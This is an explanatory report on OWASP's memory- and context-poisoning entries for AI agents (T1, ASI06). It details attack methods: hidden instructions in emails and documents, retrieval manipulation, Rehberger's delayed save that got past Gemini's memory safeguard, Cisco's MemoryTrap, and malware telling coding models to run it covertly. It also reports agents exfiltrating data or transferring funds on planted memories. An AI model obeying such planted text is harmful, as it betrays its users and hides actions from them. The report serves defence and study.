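# OWASP's guidance on memory and context poisoning in AI agents (T1 and ASI06)

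## What do OWASP's two entries say, and how do they differ?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security. Since 2025, some of that guidance has covered AI agents, which are systems where a language model plans steps and acts through tools, often across many sessions. Two entries concern attacks on what an agent remembers. T1, Memory Poisoning, is part of a taxonomy of threats, and ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, is part of a shorter list of the ten most critical risks. The entries overlap heavily and differ mainly in what counts as memory.

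### An agent and its memory

Suppose a company's staff book business travel through an AI assistant, and an employee asks it for a hotel in Lyon in March. The software around the model assembles a text from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and any background that looks relevant. The model reads this text and writes the next step, such as a search of a hotel site. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it all back to the model. This repeats until the hotel is booked. The text is called the context window, and it serves as the assistant's short-term memory. Older material drops out when the text grows too long, and the rest is lost when the session ends.

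The model does not change between sessions, so for the assistant to know next month that this employee likes quiet rooms, the software has to save a note outside the model and load it later. These notes make up the assistant's long-term memory. According to Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), commercial assistants store personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit instructions such as "always respond formally". The assistant will act on a saved instruction later, no matter who wrote it.

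The assistant also needs the company's travel policy, which may be too long to load whole. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by fetching only the passages that match a request. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a vector database stores the results. Many agents keep notes on past interactions in the same kind of store. In the set-up described in *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, the agent turns a query $q$ into a vector $\phi(q)$ of $d$ numbers and retrieves the $k$ stored entries with the highest cosine similarity to it. For an entry $m$ the similarity is

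$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(m)}{\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(m)\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software then places the $k$ entries ahead of the request in the context window. Nothing in the formula measures whether an entry is true or where it came from. A planted note about hotel refunds in Lyon can score as well as an honest one.

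People curate a policy library, whereas an agent writes to its own memory, and according to *SMSR* nearly every interaction adds at least one entry. An attacker can therefore reach the memory by the same route the agent uses to gather useful notes.

The attacker has to get text in front of the assistant, commonly through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A hotel's confirmation email might contain a line addressed to the assistant that the employee never sees. Because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, it may follow that line as though the employee had typed it. The result could be a single booking for a worse room, but in memory poisoning the line leads the assistant to save a false note, which the software may load again next month and the month after.

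### Who writes the guidance, and in what order it appeared

Both entries come from the Agentic Security Initiative, a branch of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which grew out of a Top 10 list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), the initiative's co-lead, names a core team of nine and mentions hundreds of contributors. When the agentic Top 10 came out, OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. An Expert Review Board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated the list. Contributors did much of the drafting publicly on GitHub, where a reviewer for OWASP asked the ASI06 drafters to add a sentence mapping the entry to each of the community's other frameworks.

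OWASP's guidance is voluntary, and its influence comes from organisations choosing to use it. The taxonomy, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), carries a notice that its contents are for general information and are not legal advice. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy or adapt it, even commercially. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who lead the initiative, report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to its documents in their own publications or products. The three are describing their own project, and several contributors and reviewers work for companies that sell AI security. These people have experience of the subject but also a commercial interest in it.

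OWASP published the taxonomy in February 2025 and a public draft of ASI06 that autumn. In December 2025 it released the finished Top 10 and version 1.1 of the taxonomy, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues called a minor update to align it with the new list. A year later, OWASP (2025) still offered the 9 December 2025 edition of the Top 10 on a page that also listed resources from November 2026.

OWASP has since added companion material, including a reference implementation for ASI06. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as an open-source tool that screens what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. The initiative has also released a new edition of its report on the state of agentic security. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2026 edition catalogues recorded vulnerabilities, vendor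 advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats.

### T1: a threat to check for

The taxonomy is a tool for threat modelling, which means examining a system's design for what could go wrong. Version 1.1 has 17 threats, T1 to T17, and a decision path that leads a developer to the ones that apply. In step 1, the developer considers whether the agent determines its own steps towards a goal. Step 2 is the question "Does the AI agent rely on stored memory for decision-making?" A developer of the travel assistant would answer yes, which leads to two threats: memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination attacks (T5).

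OWASP defines T1 as the exploitation of an AI's short-term and long-term memory "to introduce malicious or false data and exploit the agent's context". It says this can lead to altered decisions and unauthorised operations. In a longer description, OWASP explains that attacks on short-term memory exploit the limits of the context window, so that an agent repeats a sensitive operation or loads manipulated data. Attacks on long-term memory inject false information across sessions, which can corrupt knowledge bases, expose private data or help an attacker gain privileges.

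OWASP's T1 description gives two ways to poison an agent's memory. Where each user has an isolated memory, an attacker can use direct prompt injection, which means typing the malicious text to the agent. Where users share a memory, one user can corrupt it for the others. The hotel email fits neither case well, since its sender is not a user of the assistant. OWASP discusses indirect injection elsewhere in the taxonomy, but a developer who read only the T1 description could easily underestimate the risk of memory poisoning through mail and web pages.

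### ASI06: a wider idea of memory

Unlike T1, ASI06 is part of the Top 10, a shortlist built on the taxonomy and meant to focus attention on the gravest risks. Sotiropoulos calls the entry "Memory & Context Injection" on a slide marked as a release candidate, but later in the same deck uses the published name, "Memory & Context Poisoning".

The one-sentence definition on that slide covers adversaries who poison RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden or risky behaviour "across sessions or agents". Sotiropoulos's fuller explanation counts summaries, RAG entries, cached state and outputs saved for later steps as long-term memory. An attacker puts forged or misleading content into any of these, or into the context window, and the agent treats it as true in later tasks. *Memory & Context Poisoning Vulnerability in LLM*, by the security-training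 company SecureFlag, describes the entry in much the same way and adds that the effect continues after the original attack message has gone.

The security vendor PointGuard AI sorts the entry's contents into five patterns in *OWASP ASI06*:

- poisoned entries that reach a RAG store through untrusted pipelines;
- shared context that spreads an injection from one user to others;
- crafted content that the agent summarises into its memory;
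- long-term drift, where many small taints shift what the agent has stored;
- spread from one cooperating agent to another.

The autumn draft, OWASP's *ASI06*, helps explain this breadth. It quotes T1's definition word for word and reuses the taxonomy's four example scenarios with slightly more detail, but it lists RAG poisoning first among its examples and shared user context second. It also includes a category called cognitive drift, a slow and unintended divergence between an agent's memory and the real world. This covers imprecise blending of old memories, stale entries and errors made while compressing a chat history, none of which needs an attacker. In PointGuard AI's summary of the published entry, drift appears only as the result of repeated taints. If that summary is accurate, the final entry keeps more strictly to attacks than the draft does.

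The two entries differ most in practice on RAG. The taxonomy that contains T1 treats RAG security as a foundational LLM issue and refers readers to the LLM Top 10 for the detail, while ASI06 includes RAG poisoning among its main examples. A developer concerned about a forged page in the travel company's policy library would therefore find the case in ASI06, but would have to consult another document if working from T1. Both entries cover a false note in the assistant's own memory.

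The taxonomy's division is not entirely clean, because T1's description also mentions corrupted knowledge bases and the vector databases that hold long-term embeddings. ASI06's broader scope is reasonable, since a policy page from a knowledge base and a note saved in the agent's memory reach the model through the same retrieval step, and the model has little basis for distinguishing them once they are in the context window. But a single label can obscure the different routes attackers use to poison a curated library and a memory that the agent writes for itself.

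### Where memory poisoning borders on other threats

OWASP gave memory and context poisoning its own entry, separate from prompt injection, because its effects persist. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), written by the co-lead of the ASI06 entry, argues that the problem is corrupted context that stays available and shapes later planning and tool use, rather than a model's single exposure to something malicious. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has since studied a delayed form of the attack, which it calls sleeper memory poisoning. In this form, a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user, which can lie dormant and re-emerge in several later conversations.

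When the false hotel note takes effect in May, the employee's request is innocent, so a filter that checks the request will find nothing. Deleting the March email does not remove the note. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the developer Will Velida observes that the gap in time also makes it harder to connect the harm with the original injection.

Still, both entries count the context window as memory, which blurs the distinction between memory poisoning and prompt injection. A malicious email that misleads the assistant during one session and leaves nothing behind is ordinary prompt injection, yet it also puts false content into short-term memory. A more workable test for memory poisoning is whether the content still has an effect after the task in which it arrived. By that test, the two threats often form one attack, in which a prompt injection plants false content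 that stays in memory.

The distinction between memory poisoning and training-data poisoning is clearer. Corrupting training data changes the model itself, usually before it is deployed, while corrupting memory changes only what the model reads in use. OWASP accordingly describes T1 as going beyond static data poisoning to the real-time poisoning of persistent memory. The distinction matters in practice because companies increasingly use memory to adapt agents without retraining them. As they do, Sotiropoulos warns, "fine-tuning-style risks move from controlled training pipelines into runtime deployments". This exposes agents to more potential attackers, because few outsiders can access a training pipeline but almost anyone can email the travel assistant.

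T1 is much less clearly separated from cascading hallucination (T5). A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that the model produces itself, and it cascades when the agent saves it, retrieves it and builds on it. For example, it is T5 if the travel assistant wrongly concludes that a hotel gives refunds and stores the claim, but T1 if a scammer's email plants the same claim. The stored text and the lost money could be identical, so only the claim's origin separates the two. OWASP doesn't apply even that distinction consistently. In one of its T5 scenarios, an attacker feeds false product details into a sales agent's responses, and the details accumulate in long-term memory, which is memory poisoning on an ordinary reading. ASI06 also overlaps with T5, since one of its nine published guidelines is to prevent an agent's own outputs from flowing automatically back into trusted memory.

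Agent communication poisoning (T12) raises a similar difficulty. The taxonomy defines it as the manipulation of the channels between agents, which includes a forged message from a booking agent to an expenses agent. Once the expenses agent saves the message, T1 applies as well. The ASI06 draft instead describes T12 as poisoning a shared agent memory system, which the taxonomy lists as one of the scenarios for T1. A team that sorts incidents by these labels will need its own rule for such cases, or will have to record more than one label.

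### Which edition of the LLM Top 10 the references mean

Both entries refer to the LLM Top 10 using the numbering of its 2025 edition. OWASP has since reordered that list. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the 2026 ranking, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security company Invicti, shows what moved.

| LLM Top 10 entry | 2025 number | 2026 number | Related agentic entry |
|---|---|---|---|
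| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | ASI06 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | ASI06 (draft) |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | T1, ASI06 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | T1, ASI06 |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | T5 |

The autumn draft also misnumbers sensitive information disclosure as LLM06, which is the number for excessive agency in the 2025 edition.

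The renumbering matters most for RAG, because nearly all the taxonomy's detail on RAG comes from its reference to LLM08:2025. In the 2026 edition, LLM08 is hidden context exposure, which covers leaks of system prompts and other concealed context. The advice on vector databases is now under LLM09, and according to Invicti its scope has not changed.

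## How does a poisoned memory change what an agent does later?

A false note can change a booking only if the software saves it, keeps it and loads it into a later session, and the model then acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) treats writing, retrieval and use as one pipeline, and counts an attack as successful only if it gets through all three stages. Storage is worth tracking separately because an agent can turn one bad note into several.

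### One false note, from March to May

Suppose the hotel's confirmation email in March contains hidden text meant to make the travel assistant remember, falsely, that the hotel refunds prepaid bookings. The assistant reads the email while handling the trip. In some products, the model saves notes itself by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program called the memory manager reviews the session and decides what to keep. Unless the developer has added a check, neither verifies that the employee said what it is about to save, so the false refund claim can be stored as a fact about the hotel.

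The software stores the note in the same form as legitimate ones, and without a later review, the note stays as trusted as when it was saved. Its false claim can also spread to new entries. If the assistant relies on the note in April, it may save a record of having booked a "refundable" prepaid room, which repeats the claim. Deleting the original March note would leave any such records in place. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MemoryDojo* by planting one malicious passage in the results of an agent's tool call and following it through later sessions. Among the later sessions in which planted content came back, 18% to 40%, depending on the memory system, involved an entry that the agent had created or rewritten since the planting. The range was 37% to 63% when an AI optimiser had refined the attack text by trial and error.

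In May the employee asks whether a hotel in Lyon will give the money back if the trip falls through. The software now ranks its stored entries by their cosine similarity to this request. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an illustration. Let the first number stand for how much a text concerns hotels, the second for refunds and the third for trains. If the request is $q=(1,1,0)$ and the planted note is $m=(3,4,0)$, then

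$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{1\cdot 3+1\cdot 4+0\cdot 0}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+0^2}\;\sqrt{3^2+4^2+0^2}}=\frac{7}{5\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.99$$

An honest note about quiet hotel rooms, $(1,0,0)$, scores 0.71 against the same request, and a train timetable, $(0,0,1)$, scores 0.

Now suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the store holds 1,000 entries. The attacker has planted four about hotel refunds, which score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95. The only two honest entries on the subject score 0.97 and 0.93. If the software loads the top five, four of them are false, although the attacker controls only 0.4% of the store. None of the four appears when somebody asks about train times, so a spot check on other subjects would not reveal the problem. Adding a dozen honest notes about hotel refunds could push most of the planted ones out of the top five, but adding a thousand notes about trains would make no difference.

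An attacker can also improve a note's chances of retrieval. In *Hidden in Memory*, the study of dormant "sleeper" memories, the researchers had a language model reword each planted memory to raise its average similarity to a set $Q$ of requests the victim might plausibly make:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos(q,\tilde m)$$

Here $\tilde m$ is a rewording that keeps the original meaning. The attacker must guess what people will ask but doesn't need access to the store.

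The model receives the false notes as background before the employee's request, so it has no particular reason to look up the hotel's terms when the notes already seem to provide an answer. *Hidden in Memory* found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model could follow them and still appear to do what the user asked. In this example, the employee still gets a hotel. The co-lead of the ASI06 entry, writing for OWASP, therefore counts memory files as part of an agent's trusted operating environment, which deserves the scrutiny that security teams already give to credentials.

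### OWASP's scenarios

OWASP illustrates T1 with four invented attacks, which go wrong at different steps.

In the travel-booking scenario, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. The attacker then books flights without paying. OWASP's autumn draft of ASI06 adds that the agent stores its past conversations with customers, which fill up with wrong prices that it then treats as valid. The agent's first failure is to record a customer's claim as a fare. The loss also depends on the booking system using the remembered price. If the system fetched the fare from the airline at payment, it would charge the right amount whatever the agent remembered.

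The privilege-escalation scenario works differently, and calling it poisoning is a stretch because nobody has to store anything false. An attacker who wants administrator access splits the request over several sessions, starting with marginal changes to the permissions. The agent refuses some of these. According to the draft, once those refusals have dropped out of the context window, the agent becomes more accepting, and the attacker eventually gets full access. The attack works because the agent has lost the evidence that this person has asked before and been turned down. A scan of the agent's memory for malicious entries could therefore find nothing wrong.

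In the security-monitoring scenario, an attacker gradually gets an AI security system to classify malicious activity as normal. OWASP calls this "training" the system, which usually means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it learns from data. Here it has to mean changing the memory, or the case would belong under training-data poisoning. The agent looks up how it judged similar events before and follows those judgments. If the attacker has filled the record with hostile events marked harmless, the agent will classify the next one as harmless too, even though its model hasn't changed.

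Two of OWASP's longer threat models use this slow method through different inputs. In a smart-home system, the attacker feeds false sensor readings to the agent that watches the cameras until it ignores a break-in, so the poison need not be text. In a system that processes expense claims, the attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first but later approves them as normal, because of what OWASP calls its "adaptive learning process". That phrase could cover retraining as well as memory, so a team using the example would need to find out which one its own product uses.

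In the refund scenario, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in a customer-service application's shared memory, and other agents that consult that memory apply the wrong policy to their own customers. Those customers may never have dealt with the attacker or with the agent that took in the false policy. PointGuard AI lists a related case under ASI06, "cross-tenant vector bleed", in which searches made for one client return another client's entries.

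Unlike the four scenarios, OWASP's threat model for an enterprise copilot (an assistant connected to a user's mail, files and calendar) includes an attack that starts with an email like the hotel's. The attacker poisons the copilot's memory through indirect prompt injection, then extracts data every time the user interacts with it. OWASP also lists two memory attacks under tool misuse (T2), one through persistent memory and one through a vector database. In both, the agent retrieves planted content and then uses its legitimate tools to do something unauthorised.

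### What experiments have measured

OWASP's scenarios show what could happen and give no rates. Researchers have measured rates, but "attack success" means different things in different papers. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a malicious instruction into memory, and a separate figure covers its later influence on behaviour. Yang and colleagues use the same term for attacks that work at once, in the session where the malicious text arrives. A reader who wants to know how often a planted note changes a later action needs the whole chain:

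$$P(\text{write})\times P(\text{retrieve}\mid\text{write})\times P(\text{act}\mid\text{retrieve})$$

Two older attacks, both cited in the ASI06 draft, assumed an attacker with a good deal of access. PoisonedRAG planted malicious documents in the collection that a RAG system searches. AgentPoison, from 2024, put records directly into an agent's memory, and they took effect only when a later request contained a trigger phrase. Both showed that planted entries can steer a model, but not how an outsider could plant them.

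*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker uses only ordinary requests from an ordinary account. In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a plausible reason for looking under patient B instead. The agent follows that reason and saves the exchange. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the added reason until the saved request looks innocent while the saved reasoning still leads to patient B. When a clinician later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as worked examples and copies them.

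Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, web shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced and saved the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests and mishandled 76.8% of later requests about the victim term. The second figure ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The attack requires a memory that all users share. If each user had a separate one, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account.

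In that experiment, Dong and colleagues mixed the attack requests with 30 to 50 ordinary ones, but none of the ordinary requests concerned the victim term, so the honest entries offered little competition. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the memory started empty, the swap succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When they first put six honest records in the memory, two of them about the victim patient, the success rate fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with Llama.

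When the agent retrieved ten records per request instead of three, the attack's success rate rose back to 38% and 27%, because a longer list has room for less similar records. Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. That is probably right for a patient with a long history of queries, but their result suggests that the protection comes from records about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none. The test was also limited. It used a single pair of patients, weak models and a search that compared spelling instead of meaning.

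Those experiments all gave the attacker an account on the system. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, like the hotel's email. The researchers combined documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour, such as a made-up user preference, and 200 concerned actions, such as where to send files. They then started new conversations without the document and tested whether the memory came back and whether the model followed it. The table gives the results for six models that could save their own memories, when the later requests were on a related subject.

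| Model | Saved: behaviour | Saved: action | Followed once retrieved: behaviour | Followed once retrieved: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

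Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out for refusing to save the action memories, but it followed them 60% of the time when the researchers placed them in its memory. A model that refuses to save a poisoned memory may still act on one that is already there. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Anthropic's or Google's products.

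Agents retrieved the planted memory for 90% to 98% of requests on a related subject, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Across the whole attack, from saving the memory to following it, behaviour changed in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, and agents took the attacker's action in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks. Neither figure exceeded 5% for unrelated requests. The researchers measured the stages in separate tests, so multiplying the rates gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate. For GPT-5.4's actions, multiplying the rates for saving (97%), retrieving (98%) and following (83%) the memory gives about 79%, which is higher than any rate they measured for the whole attack.

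These results assume a skilled attacker. The researchers used one language model to write attack text and another to criticise it over many rounds, with feedback on which versions led to a saved memory. When they simply hid the false memory in a fake user review, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved it less than 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek saved 62% to 79% of the behaviour memories when attacked with the same simple method.

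*MemoryDojo* comes closest to how agents are used in practice. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, some of them 60 sessions long. The attacker acts only once, appending one passage to one tool result. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five open-source memory systems in turn. The next table shows in how many later tasks the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the last column, the agent had about 50 unpoisoned conversations in memory before the attack, and its tasks came from all four fields.

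| Memory system | Plain attack | Refined attack | With honest history, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Almost all the systems stored the planted text almost every time. The exception was Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session and stored the plain version in 61% of runs. The systems differed more at retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but searches a network of short facts drawn from it, and in one banking run it stored the malicious passage word for word but never returned it. The honest history also mainly affected retrieval. With A-MEM and Memora, the share of sessions in which the planted text was retrieved was over 30 percentage points lower than in mixed tasks without the history,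 but the agent was about as likely to obey the text once it was retrieved.

So a populated memory gives real protection, as Sunil and colleagues had found with much weaker models. But the low percentages in the last column are per task, and a user runs many tasks. With Memora, 5.3% of tasks went wrong, but 45% of runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each, had at least one task go wrong. The per-run figure is more relevant for someone who uses an assistant every day.

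The refined attacks also succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the text first arrived. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 19% of those first sessions and 44% of the tasks that followed, so someone watching only the first session would usually not have seen the attack succeed.

### Cognitive drift

The ASI06 draft lists several causes of cognitive drift, in which memory goes wrong without an attacker. They fit the same sequence of steps. Some arise when the agent writes to memory. For example, an employee might ask for a quiet room once because of a cold, and a summary of the conversation might record that this person always needs one. Others arise in storage, when separate memories blend together or the facts change. If a hotel changes its refund terms in April, the assistant's accurate note from March becomes false. Ageing entries can also start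 to match the wrong requests, which is a failure of retrieval.

The draft also mentions benign feedback loops, in which agents confirm each other's summaries or plans. A booking agent might note that a hotel is probably refundable, and an expenses agent might read the note and record the booking as refundable. When the booking agent later finds that record, the record looks like a second source, although both entries come from the same guess.

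The remaining cause is an incomplete rollback, which happens when someone cleans up after poisoning or an error but misses part of the damage. Yang and colleagues found that planted content spreads into later entries, so a clean-up could easily miss some of it. For example, an administrator might remove the hotel's false note from March but leave the April record of a "refundable" booking, and the assistant would go on relying on it. Nothing in the April record looks like an attack, because the assistant wrote it as a summary of what it had done.

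## Which real incidents bear on the guidance?

The experiments measured attacks in test set-ups, and there is less public evidence about products that people use. That evidence consists mostly of demonstrations by researchers, along with promotional attempts by ordinary companies and, since spring 2026, malware that rewrites the settings of AI coding tools. None of these accounts identifies a person who lost money or data because an assistant relied on a false memory.

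### Demonstrations by researchers

When OWASP launched the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues gave one example for ASI06, the "Gemini Memory Attack". Google had added long-term memory to its assistant Gemini for paying subscribers, and security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a document could corrupt it. He describes the result in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

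As a defence, Gemini already generally avoided calling sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got round this by delaying the save. In his test, the user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add to its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave an ordinary reply, followed by a question that invited one. When the user answered, Gemini treated the save as if the user had just requested it. Rehberger planted false personal details this way, including an age of 102, and they stayed in the saved information that Gemini uses across sessions.

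Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but left open a possible fix. That rating is defensible for a chatbot that gets a user's age wrong, especially since Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that luring a user into sending one more message is probably not hard and the effect on an individual could still be significant. The same trick would matter more in an assistant that books travel or sends files.

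In the ASI06 example, Rehberger, a researcher, carried out a working attack on a real product but did not show that anyone had used it on a real victim. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the risks on their list as "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters".

Other researchers have attacked Gemini-powered assistants by different routes, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) quotes their paper, which demonstrates 14 attack scenarios and includes permanent memory poisoning among its five classes of threat.

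In October 2025, Jay Chen and Royce Lu of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, published an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents. According to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*, the attacker tricks the victim into giving a chatbot the address of a malicious web page. Text on the page distorts the software's summary of the session, which carries the attacker's instructions into long-term memory. In a later session, the agent sends the user's data to the attacker. Because the summariser writes to memory, a rule against calling a memory tool would not have stopped this attack. Roval AI, which sells software for governing agents, does not report any real victims or a response from Amazon.

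Researchers from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation attacked ElizaOS, a framework behind many cryptocurrency agents. An ElizaOS agent can share one memory across platforms such as Discord and X. Text the researchers planted on one platform led the agent to make an unauthorised transfer when a legitimate user made a request on another. The case was linked to ASI06 later, and the link is not settled. In May 2026, a contributor, ppcvote (2026), proposed in *ASI Tracker* that OWASP add the case to its public tracker of agent incidents, and the proposal was still open in June.

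### MemoryTrap

The most detailed demonstration concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Cisco researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang found that one routine installation could change the assistant's behaviour in every project on a developer's machine. An ASI06 co-lead who works at Cisco later presented the finding on OWASP's site, under the name MemoryTrap, as an example of "the exact risk ASI06 is meant to highlight". The example fits ASI06 well, but the co-lead was promoting their employer's research.

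The attack starts when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a code repository. The assistant offers to install the packages the project needs, and the developer agrees. One package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, which is an old way of attacking software projects. In Cisco's test, the script overwrote the memory files of every project. It also changed the global configuration of Claude Code's hooks, which are commands that run at set moments. The hook it used ran before every prompt and put its output directly into the model's context. Another change turned the memory feature on at each launch, even if the developer had turned it off. All these changes persisted across new sessions and reboots.

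At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds the model's main instructions. Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the assistant obeyed on every prompt. They then planted false security rules. When they asked where to keep a secret API key, the assistant recommended writing it into the project's shared source code and gave no warning.

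Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, so a false memory no longer had the same authority. It didn't accept that the script's ability to write to those files was a flaw. In Anthropic's view, the user's account on the machine is fully trusted, scripts running under it may change settings and memories, and users are responsible for vetting what they install.

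Anthropic has a point, because a script with that much access could steal the developer's passwords immediately without touching the assistant's memory. But poisoning the memory lets the attack persist. A developer could remove the malicious package and still receive bad advice, which might then spread to colleagues through the code. However, Cisco's work was a proof of concept, and Cisco reported no victims.

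### Attempts in the wild

In a February 2026 study of "AI recommendation poisoning", Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a company favourably. The companies included finance, health and legal businesses, recipe sites and one security vendor. Microsoft says that every case involved a legitimate business rather than hackers or scammers.

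The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions add whole passages of marketing copy. Unlike the hotel's hidden email text, this instruction arrives through the user's own input box, so a defence that separates user requests from outside content could easily miss it. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a website plugin, whose makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

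Microsoft did not show that any of the 50 prompts had altered a real user's memory. In an example it staged with a fictional website, one click led an assistant to list the site as a trusted source, so the method can work. But Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It had also added protections to Copilot, where it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It gives no figures for clicks, saved memories or changed recommendations, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

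The figure of 50 is also easy to misread because it counts different prompts, each of which might have gone out in a single email or in thousands. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, misreports the 50 prompts as more than 50 companies. Roval AI says the attempts took place "at 31 different companies", which makes the companies that sent the prompts sound like the victims.

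Criminals have also used a route much like MemoryTrap's. In May 2026, SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* identified five malicious packages that used Claude Code's hooks to gain a lasting foothold in coding sessions. In July, Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* described a more ambitious attack, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through public collections of software packages. The worm searches a developer's machine for the settings of specific AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, and adds a command that runs the malware at the start of each session. It also steals credentials and spreads to every repository that the developer's access allows.

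For coding tools that take standing instructions from a text file, the worm instead plants an instruction for the model to run the malware without telling the user. Tenable does not connect the worm with ASI06, but this method fits the entry closely because the model treats the planted text as trusted guidance across sessions. The start-up command fits less well because the software runs it directly, regardless of the model's memory or context. Tenable recommends mandatory review of these files but doesn't report how often models followed the planted text.

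### Confirmed harm

The clearest damage comes from a campaign that was still active in August 2026. *ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the attackers steal credentials from developers and automated build systems, then use them to compromise more packages and repositories. In some of those repositories, the attackers added a Claude Code hook and a similar task for the code editor VS Code. Opening the project could then launch the malware, even if the developer installed no package.

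ChainDrop had real victims, but it is only indirect evidence about memory poisoning, because the coding assistant served as a launcher and the theft didn't depend on a model acting on false information. The campaign does support the ASI06 co-lead's view that hooks and local settings need the same protection as memory files.

A financial loss in March 2025 also nearly fits ASI06. An attacker broke into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an autonomous trading agent, and queued two prompts that directed it to transfer 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. In a proposal for the OWASP tracker, Ppcvote classifies the incident as privilege abuse and goal hijacking, without an ASI06 tag. The queued prompts could count as context under the entry's broad definition, but the attack relied on access to the dashboard and didn't require a false memory to persist between tasks.

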